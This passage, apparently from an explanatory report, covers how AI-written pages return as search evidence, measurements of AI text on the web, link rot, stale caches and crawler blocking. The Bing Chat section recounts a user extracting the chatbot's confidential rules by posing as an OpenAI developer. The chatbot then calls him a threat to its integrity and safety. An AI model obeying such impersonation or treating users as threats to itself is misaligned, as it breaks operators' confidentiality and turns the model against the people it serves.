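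Developers who keep their weights private have another option because they also control the search tool. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering sensitive knowledge out of the training data and keeping it in a separate database that the model can consult only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. For this to work, the developer would also have to keep that knowledge out of other users' web results, but Llama Guard missed most of the pages that directly helped with a harmful act.

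## AI-written text returning as evidence

Language models now write a growing share of web pages, so a model that searches the web can retrieve a claim that it, or another model, made up. The search tool still treats the page as evidence from outside the AI system.

Suppose that no page gives the opening year of Millbrook's town hall. A false year could then spread in five steps:

1. A travel site has a model write a page about the town. The weights don't contain the year, so the model writes a plausible one, 1897.
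2. A crawler copies the page, and a search engine indexes it.
3. Someone asks an assistant when the town hall opened. The search returns the travel page, because no other page gives a year.
4. The assistant answers "1897" and links to the page, so the guess now has a citation.
5. A local blogger copies the answer into a post, and the next assistant finds two pages that agree.

Unlike deliberate planting, this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. The first step is also likely enough, since the models in Li's tests answered more than a third of the questions about years incorrectly. The blogger's post adds no evidence because it rests on the same guess, but a system that counts pages would count it as confirmation.

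This loop differs from model collapse, which damages a model's weights during training. Druck and Smith explain model collapse with a die. In ten rolls, there is a (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 16% chance that a two never comes up. If that happens and someone reweights the die to match those rolls, it can never show a two again. A model trained on its own output loses rare words and ideas in the same way, and repeated training makes the loss worse. The retrieval loop leaves the weights unchanged and needs no new training, so it can begin within a day of a page's publication. One page can make a large difference because a model reads only a handful of pages per question.

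### How much of the web models write

Researchers estimate the amount of AI-written text with detectors, programs that judge from patterns in the wording whether a model wrote a text. Suppose a detector flags a share F of all pages, wrongly flags a share f of human-written ones and catches a share s of AI-written ones. The true share is then:

(F − f) / (s − f)

Four recent counts of AI-written text draw on Common Crawl. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite ran 55,400 English articles through three commercial detectors. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrected the result for detector errors. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) is based on almost half a million English pages from the past five years, including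 10,000 from July 2026. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 pages from each site to find sites that consist mostly of AI-written text.

| | AI-written | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New English articles, early 2026 (Graphite) | 49.9% | 1.4–1.8% | 0.1–2.0% |
| All pages, August 2026 (Visokay and colleagues) | 24%, after correction | 4.5% in English, 28.5% on bilingual pages | about 28% in English, 64% in other languages |
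| English pages, July 2026 (Pew Research Center) | 10%, uncorrected | about 1% | no correction made |
| Sites first archived January–July 2026 (He and colleagues) | 20.9% | 0.12% of sites | about 2% of sites by older models, far more by new ones |

Detector errors barely change the estimated share of new articles that are AI-written. With the averages for the three detectors, the formula gives (0.499 − 0.017) / (0.989 − 0.017) ≈ 49.6%, down from 49.9% before correction. This assumes that the detectors work as well on real articles as on the test articles, which three models wrote without human editing. The share has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

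The two estimates for existing pages are harder to reconcile. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33% for English-only pages, more than three times Pew's figure, although both teams used the same open detector. If the detector also missed 28% of AI-written pages in Pew's sample and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the corrected figure would be (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01) ≈ 13%. Pew flagged only about 1% of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it probably used a stricter setting, which would miss more AI text. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. Their estimate relies mostly on this detector, because a second one did barely better than chance on real web pages. The true share of English pages could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

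The definitions also differ. Visokay and colleagues count pages that a model only edited, while Graphite counts an article only if most of its text appears to come from AI. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that many writers now use AI for an outline or a draft, which makes it harder to separate human-written articles from AI-written ones.

He and colleagues treat their figure as a minimum. Their detector missed every test site written by five of the nine 2026 models they tried. That may be why their share was higher, at 25%, for sites first archived in early 2025.

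AI-written text is less common on prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues found it on 12% of pages from the sites best connected to other important sites, and on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. They found it on about 6% of .gov pages. A question about Millbrook's dog walkers is therefore more likely to lead to AI-written pages than one about tax law.

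### What AI systems cite

The share of cited pages that are AI-written depends heavily on the question and the product. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) found that about 16% of the pages that four assistants cited were probably AI-written. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

Druck and Smith found a much higher figure for ChatGPT, 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. In Graphite's tests, the detector they used wrongly flagged 1.4% of human-written articles and missed only 0.1% of AI-written ones, so its known errors can't explain the difference. Most of their questions were requests to compare products, places or people, which attract a lot of marketing text. For general advice questions, the June figure was 27.5%. They also counted pages that mix human and AI writing.

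Druck and Smith both work at Graphite, whose report on new articles states that AI-written articles "largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT". That claim comes from an earlier study and is very unlikely to be true of the questions in Druck and Smith's 2026 test.

Search engines don't seem to do much to keep AI-written pages out of their top results. For 44% of 10,000 how-to queries, He and colleagues found at least one mostly AI-written site among Bing's first ten results, and these sites ranked only slightly lower than others. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes a study by Kakimov and colleagues in which Google's AI Overviews, on questions that affect people's money or lives, cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers allowed for search rank.

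### More AI-written pages, the same accuracy

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) tested how answers change as AI-written pages accumulate. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and downloaded ten Google results for each. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then wrote 20 articles per question. For each article, they gave the model a random selection of the ten original pages and told it to write like a search-optimisation specialist, using distinctive keywords from the originals.

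The researchers added the articles one at a time, until they made up 20 of the 30 pages for each question. At each stage, either BM25 or a language model picked the ten best pages, and GPT-5-nano answered from those.

| AI-written share of all pages | Share of top ten, BM25 | Share of top ten, model | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
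| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Yu, Kim and Kim call this state "deceptively healthy", because steady accuracy hides the loss of human-written sources. But a larger model judged 67% of their AI-written articles correct, compared with 52% of the originals, probably because an article that combines several pages is more likely to contain the answer than any one of them. Both ranking methods may have favoured the articles for their content and keywords, regardless of who wrote them.

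It is stranger that accuracy didn't rise. If the original pages and AI rewrites in BM25's top ten were correct at their average rates, the share of correct pages rose from 52% to about 64% (0.81 × 67% + 0.19 × 52%). The most likely reason accuracy stayed flat is that 20 rewrites of ten pages add little information to the originals.

The sources have also become less independent. If one original page gives a wrong date, several articles may repeat it, and a system that requires two sources to agree would accept the date. The experiment didn't measure this. It also didn't run the full loop, because GPT-5-nano wrote every article from the original pages, never from another AI-written article.

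On the real web, separate sites may also share an owner. He et al. found 18 mostly AI-written sites that collected advertising revenue through the same account. Together they had more than 290,000 posts, and each site credited all its articles to a single invented author.

In a second run, Yu, Kim and Kim added articles meant to be false. GPT-5-nano wrote them without the originals, then replaced names and figures with plausible wrong ones. About 38% still counted as correct, so the replacements often missed the fact that mattered. When these articles made up two thirds of the pages, they took 19% of the places in BM25's top ten and less than 0.1% in the language model's. Accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 67.9% with the language model.

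These articles lacked the keywords taken from the originals, so they may have ranked low because they matched the questions badly rather than because they were false. The planted texts in PoisonedRAG closely matched the questions and led to the false answer almost every time.

### When a model retrieves its own articles

Druck and Smith did simulate the full loop. They collected the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for 1,019 questions, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" In each round, a model answered a question ten times from the same set of pages and then expanded one or more of its answers into articles. The simulation had three versions:

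- The articles replace all the pages in every round.
- One article replaces one page in every round.
- Each article joins a growing pool that still contains the original pages, and a search picks the ten best excerpts.

To measure diversity, the researchers compared the ten answers within each round. For questions that asked for names, they counted the answers as collapsed if all ten named exactly the same people, products or places. For general advice, they used a language model to compare ten of the 45 possible pairs of answers, and counted the answers as collapsed if every compared pair had essentially the same content.

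Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. The table shows the version that replaces one page per round:

| Share of questions with collapsed answers | Names, start | Names, end | Advice, start | Advice, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3% | 80% | 7% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 92% | 11% | 98% |

Each figure is based on 45 to 101 questions, and GPT-5.2 Chat started from different pages than the other two models, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The most realistic version, with a search, also led to collapse in 74% of a larger set of 742 questions about names.

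After five rounds of the question about Twitch streamers, every name appeared in either all ten answers or none. One streamer who had been in half the answers was in all of them, while another who had appeared often was in none. Different names remained each time the researchers repeated the simulation, so the agreement doesn't show that the model had found the best answer.

When one of the model's own articles replaced a single page, the answers to 23% of the questions about names collapsed, compared with 29% when its articles replaced every page. With only one page replaced, the model cited 39% of its own articles, 9% of the other AI-written pages and 7% of the human-written ones.

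AI-written text in general can't explain the collapse, because about 40% of the starting pages were already AI-written and the first answers still varied. Druck and Smith suspect that models prefer their own writing. Among pages that a model rated as equally direct, relevant and well organised, the gap was still 38% to 13%. But each article fully answered the exact question, and the researchers didn't test articles by a different model or a person. An equally complete article by a person might narrow the results just as much.

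The simulation also leaves out everything other people would publish in the meantime, so 79.6% is not a forecast for the web. Druck and Smith say they haven't proved that such a collapse is already happening.

Filtering out AI-written pages would not fully prevent AI output from returning as evidence. A journalist might ask a chatbot for the best films of all time, then write an article about its list in her own words. No detector would flag the article, but its selection of films would still come from the chatbot.

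### The "Perspectives" update

A false claim about Google has already spread in much this way. In *The AI Slop Loop* (Search Engine Journal, 2026), Lily Ray, who works in search optimisation, describes asking Perplexity for the latest news in her field. The answer included a "Perspective" update that Google had supposedly made to its ranking system in September 2025. Ray knew that Google hadn't named such updates in years. Perplexity had cited two posts on search-optimisation agencies' blogs, both of which she judged to be AI-written.

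The story about the fake Google update appeared on several sites. In 2026, ChatGPT and Google's own AI search features still described in detail what the update had supposedly changed. Google doesn't publish pages about updates that never happened, so a search for this one mostly finds pages by people who made it up or believed it. But when Ray asked a chatbot follow-up questions, it seemed able to identify the update as fake.

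In her account, the made-up update began in one AI-written article, and automated sites copied it from one another until there were enough citations for AI systems to accept it. She shows that the false pages existed and that assistants cited them, but not which page came first or whether a model or a person invented the update.

### Writing to the web without meaning to

If a model's output ends up on the web and a later search finds it, the web has carried information from one conversation to another. This can happen even when the product has no memory of its own.

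An early example involves Bing Chat, which Microsoft opened to its first users in February 2023. *Bing* (Willison, 2023) reports that a student named Marvin von Hagen got the chatbot to print its confidential rules by posing as an OpenAI developer, then wrote about them on Twitter. When he later asked Bing Chat what it knew about him, it searched for his name, found his posts and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety".

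Bing Chat kept no record of earlier conversations. It could refer to its leaked rules only because von Hagen had published them and a search engine had found his posts. He was writing for other people, and neither he nor Microsoft meant to give the chatbot a memory.

Another user gave Bing Chat a link to Willison's article, which quotes the chatbot insisting that the year was 2022. Bing Chat replied that Willison had made the conversation up. It had no record of its own to check, but it had accepted one published account of its behaviour and rejected another. These are single replies that users posted online, mostly as screenshots, although Willison was fairly confident that the strange conversations in his article were real.

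Hu and colleagues use "memory" in a narrower sense, in which an agent forms and revises its own memories. Bing Chat could do neither. People chose what to publish and picked the strangest conversations, so anyone who relied on this record would get a distorted picture of how the chatbot usually behaved.

Deletion is also unreliable. In January 2026, Ray deliberately published an AI-written article about another invented Google update, which the company had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Google's AI Overviews repeated the story within 24 hours. She deleted the article after learning that other sites and news feeds had spread it, but that removed only her own copy. When an AI assistant's output reaches the web, the assistant usually can't delete even the first copy, because the page belongs to someone else.

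A system also cannot easily prove who wrote a page. A detector estimates whether a model wrote it, but not which model or whether someone changed the text afterwards. Druck and Smith could not identify which of the AI-written pages that ChatGPT cited were based on its own answers. Even a detector's estimate that a model wrote a text can be disputed. Visokay and colleagues mention the Caine Prize for African Writing, which in October 2026 put its winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI.

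A developer could sign a model's output with a cryptographic key so that a later system could confirm where an unaltered copy came from, but the signature would not show whether the text is true. Otto can trust his notebook because he learned the museum's address before he wrote it down, whereas the model's "1897" was only a guess.

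## Whether pages stay online and open to AI systems

Lily Ray couldn't get her invented Google update off the web once other sites had copied it. Yet many useful pages disappear even though nobody wants them gone. Other pages stay online, but their owners block AI systems from opening them. In both cases, a system that uses the web as a memory can no longer look up something it once could.

### How fast pages disappear

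For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center took about 91,000 pages from each year's Common Crawl between 2013 and 2023 and tried to open them in October 2023.

| Year of the crawl | Approximate time since the crawl | Pages no longer accessible |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Half a year | 8% |
| 2022 | One and a half years | 15% |
| 2018 | Five and a half years | 31% |
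| 2013 | Ten and a half years | 38% |

Across all years, a quarter of the pages were gone. In most cases the site still worked and only the page was missing. The true losses are probably higher, because the team counted a page as lost only when an error code clearly showed that the page or its server no longer worked. It did not count pages that blocked its program or pages whose text had changed.

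If 8% of the surviving pages disappeared every half year, 83% would be gone after ten and a half years (1 − 0.92²¹), more than twice the measured 38%. So pages that last a year or two tend to last much longer. The 2013 crawl also included old pages that had already proved durable. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) describes an Old Dominion University study with the same pattern. Of 27.3 million addresses from 1996 to 2021, about 65% were dead in 2023, and most of those had failed within their first few years. A new page about Millbrook's election is therefore more likely to disappear in the coming year than one that has been online since 2013.

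### When the source of an answer changes

Suppose an assistant reports on election night that Okafor leads by 200 votes, with a link to the county's results page. By morning, the county has replaced the partial count with the final one. The answer was correct when given and the link still works, but the page no longer supports the answer.

*Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) cites research from 2016 in which more than 75% of the web pages cited in scholarly articles had changed since the citation. Many of these changes may have been trivial, such as a new menu.

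Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, checked whether pages still support the claims that cite them. The test used 6,156 pairs of a claim and a web source, from answers that AI systems had written by 2023 and experts had then reviewed. In October 2026, a simple program tried to open each source again:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The page or site no longer exists | 11.0% |
| The site refused the program, or the attempt failed in some other way | 36.4% |
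| Something arrived, but not the page's main content | 12.2% |
| The page arrived in usable form | 40.5% |

Among cases where the page was usable and had supported the claim in 2023, only 5.8% had lost that support. The figure rose to 21.9% when Zhang counted every response the servers had labelled a success, because many of these were error messages, tests to check that the visitor was human, or empty templates. A checker that relies on the server's label would therefore report that the content had changed when, in most of these cases, it had failed to get the page.

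These figures come from one location over three days, and a language model judged both the pages and the support they gave. The share of refusals would differ for another program or network. But after three years, refusals and other failures outnumbered missing pages by more than three to one, so access was a bigger obstacle than pages disappearing.

### Dead links and invented ones

A link in an AI answer may also fail because the model made up the address. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links from ten AI systems and found that 5% to 18% didn't open. They looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. If the archive had no copy, they counted the address as invented.

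| | Links that failed | Failed and archived | Failed and never archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |

The last column probably overstates how many addresses were invented, because the archive is incomplete. When the Internet Archive looked up all 5.4 million addresses from the Pew study, 26% were dead, including 16% that were archived. So about 38% of the dead pages were real pages with no archived copy. At that rate, the 6.6% archived failures for OpenAI's agent would come with about 4% unarchived ones, so the agent may not have invented any addresses. The same reasoning explains only about 3 of Gemini's 13.3 points. Pages that AI systems cite are probably better archived than random ones, in which case more of the failures would be invented addresses.

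A system can remove most broken links by testing them before it answers. One tool that does this cut the share of broken links from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links in the final answers, often because sites blocked it, and it doesn't check whether a page supports the claim.

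### Old copies in live search

AI search services may answer from an outdated version of a page. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up websites, asked AI search services about a page, changed it and asked again. OpenAI's service began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more.

The services had kept a copy and reused it, even for other customers. A site can state how long others may keep a copy of a page, but these three services largely ignored that limit. Anthropic's service also stored failed attempts to load a page, and could still report the page as broken up to 11 hours after the researchers had repaired it.

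On public pages with constantly rising numbers, such as a count of recent earthquakes, Google's service was almost always current. OpenAI's was typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. Such delays hardly matter when someone asks what year a town hall opened, but on election night they can change which candidate the assistant names as the leader. Only Anthropic's service showed the researchers when it had fetched a page.

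### How a site refuses

A site's owner has several ways to keep AI systems out:

- A file called robots.txt lists which crawlers may read which parts of the site. It is a request, and a crawler can ignore it.
- Network blocking makes the server, or a company such as Cloudflare, turn away requests that seem to come from certain programs.
- A login or paywall hides the text from everyone without an account.
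- Paid crawling lets a program in if its operator pays.

The AI company's reason for wanting the page also matters. One crawler collects text for training, and the model's weights may keep a fact long after the page has gone. Another program fetches a page when a user asks a question and puts it into the context window for that answer. A third builds the index that the system searches. An owner might refuse the first and welcome the other two, so OpenAI uses a different name for each: GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot.

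Websites refused AI crawlers much more often after OpenAI announced GPTBot in 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the websites behind three large training collections. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text came from sites whose robots.txt completely shut out at least one major AI developer or archive. By April 2024 the share was 5% to 7% overall and 20% to 33% among the largest and best-maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of the text in one collection, C4, and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt. Longpre and colleagues note that robots.txt has no legal force, while terms of service may give an owner some basis for a lawsuit.

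Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, counted sites rather than text, so their figures don't continue that series. They read the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites in August and September 2025:

| Program | Purpose | Sites that shut it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Training | 10.6% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Training | 9.1% |
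| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Users' questions | 6.5% |
| Claude-Web (Anthropic) | Users' questions | 6.1% |
| Googlebot | Google Search | 4.0% |

Most sites allowed all of these programs, but many of the best sources blocked at least one. Among news outlets that a rating service considered highly factual, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with low ratings. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) likewise finds that reputable news sites keep adding to the AI crawlers they block. A developer that obeys robots.txt therefore loses access to good reporting faster than to bad reporting. News outlets of every kind blocked ChatGPT-User less often than GPTBot, so blocking should affect live search less than training.

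### Whether the programs obey

Earlier research that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite found that the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta followed robots.txt. Programs that fetch pages for users are less consistent. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's program requested robots.txt before opening pages, but OpenAI's never did. OpenAI argues that a person starts each fetch, so robots.txt rules "may not apply". xAI's program identified itself as an ordinary browser. It sent about six requests per question, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks in total, so a site could hardly recognise it or block it by name.

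OpenAI's argument has some merit. Nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt before it opens a page for a reader, and an assistant that opens one page for one user acts much like a browser. But OpenAI's service also used the page to answer other people's questions for at least half an hour, which a browser doesn't do. The more often a company reuses its copies of pages, the more its fetching resembles crawling for an index.

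Site owners who can't rely on requests to keep crawlers out block them at the network level. Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). A year later it divided them into three categories: Search, Agent and Training. On new sites from 15 September 2026, the default is to allow Search crawlers on pages with advertisements and block the other two, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules* (2026). Googlebot crawls for both search and training, so a site that blocked training would also have blocked Googlebot and risked disappearing from Google.

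On the day the rule took effect, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced controls that let site owners stay in search while refusing AI training, under a model Cloudflare shares with Apple, Google and Microsoft. The controls make the choice about training easier, but if owners refuse agents, their pages are still left out of answers that depend on those agents.

The default also affects which pages about Millbrook an assistant can read. The local newspaper depends on advertising, so its election report would be closed to agents unless the paper changed the setting. A candidate's campaign site has no advertisements and would stay open.

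### Who pays for the page

Publishers have an economic reason to refuse AI systems access to their pages. Search engines that copied those pages used to send back readers, who saw advertisements or took out subscriptions. When an AI system uses a page to answer a question, the reader often doesn't visit the page.

In March 2025, Pew recorded the browsing of 900 people in the United States. According to *terms.txt* (2026), these users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a source in the summary in only 1% of visits with a summary. Some of the gap may exist because Google shows summaries mostly for questions that a few sentences can answer.

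Suppose the Millbrook newspaper spends $200 covering a council meeting and earns 2 cents per visit. It needs 10,000 visits to break even. At a click rate of 15%, that takes about 66,700 searches. At 9%, including clicks on links in the summary, the same searches bring 6,000 visits and $120. If the summaries caused the whole difference, the paper would lose $80 on the report and might not send anyone to the next meeting, which would leave the assistant with no report to retrieve.

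An AI company could make up the $80 by paying about 0.12 cents per search, which adds little to the 4 cents assumed earlier for a lookup. Payment per fetch works less well because, if the searches are spread over a month and the company stores the page for a day at a time, it needs only about 30 fetches, so the paper would have to charge $2.67 for each.

According to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*, Cloudflare has turned its 2025 Pay Per Crawl program into Pay Per Use, which pays owners when their content appears in a chatbot's answer. The announcement named only two partners, Ceramic.AI and You.com. Most publishers can't expect much income from the program unless the companies behind the most popular assistants join.

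Cloudflare has also compared how many pages companies crawl with how many visitors they send. *Towards an Agent-First Web* reports that in mid-2025, Google's search crawler read about 14 pages for each visitor Google sent, while OpenAI's crawlers read about 1,700 and Anthropic's about 73,000. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, so it benefits from such figures. The figures also combine crawling for search with crawling for training, which doesn't send visitors to sites. Still, given ratios like these, a site owner might see little to lose by blocking AI crawlers.

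Wikipedia doesn't run ads, but it depends on readers for donations and new volunteers. AI crawlers also raise its costs. Chen and colleagues write that Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, reported crawlers favouring rarely read articles. Wikimedia's regional servers don't keep copies of these articles, so its central data centres have to deliver them.

Other owners want AI systems to repeat their pages. A shop, for example, earns money from a sale wherever the customer heard of the product. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that fewer than 10% of leading retailers block AI crawlers, while the share among the top 500 news sites is several times higher, though below 60%. If AI answers keep replacing visits to websites and nobody pays for those answers, the open web will probably hold relatively more marketing and less reporting.

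Some publishers have sold access instead. The Wall Street Journal, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers and blocked those of other AI companies, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. Such deals can leave one assistant with a good source for a question when another has none.

### Archives, licences and public indexes

A developer who doesn't want to depend on live pages can use a collection that someone else maintains. The table compares five collections on the properties of a usable memory. The entries are judgements, and those for a public European index are expectations of what it could offer.

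| | Coverage | Findability | Persistence | Integrity | Who can write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Part of the open web | None until someone builds an index | High, as dated copies | As mixed as the web | Anyone with a page it crawls |
| Internet Archive | Wide, with gaps | Good if the address is known | High, as dated copies | As mixed as the web | Anyone with a page it saves |
| Licensed collection | Narrow | Good if well indexed | As long as the contract | Usually edited | The publisher's staff |
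| Wikipedia's paid feed | Encyclopedia topics | Good | High, with old versions | Good, with some errors | Almost anyone, with volunteers checking |
| Public European index | Sites that admit its crawler | Depends on its ranking rules | Depends on whether it keeps copies | As mixed as the web | Anyone with a page it crawls |

According to *pew research on link rot* (2024), the Internet Archive, founded in 1996, set out to deliver single pages to readers, while Common Crawl later aimed to give researchers the web in bulk. A developer can build a datastore from Common Crawl, but needs the Internet Archive to find out what a page contained on a particular day. The Memento protocol lets software request such a dated version. An assistant that saved the county's page on election night and linked to that copy would give the reader the partial count it had used.

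Some sites block the Internet Archive and Common Crawl too. The Internet Archive held copies of about 72% of the addresses in Pew's sample. Another 18% were still online but not archived, so they will be lost if their owners remove them. The Internet Archive lists blocking, logins, paywalls and pages that need a browser to assemble their text among the obstacles to archiving. Common Crawl still has older copies of much that it can no longer collect. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the pre-2024 material in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of Common Crawl's educational text, came from sites that had closed those pages to Common Crawl's crawler by August 2025.

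The options also differ in who controls them. Non-profit organisations run both archives and decide what to collect and what to remove. The publisher and the AI company jointly control a licensed collection, and either can end the contract. The Wikimedia Foundation would set the price and terms of Wikipedia's feed, but volunteers decide what the articles contain. Public institutions could run a European index under published ranking rules, which would remove the dependence on a search company's secret rules. Website owners could still refuse its crawler, and the index would need public money every year to stay current.

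For questions about Millbrook, a licence with the local newspaper would do the most for integrity and controlled writing, but few AI companies will negotiate with every small-town paper. The Internet Archive may have last year's council minutes, and Wikipedia may have the town's history. To answer questions about last week's election, the assistant still has to open the county's page, which it can do only if the county allows it access.
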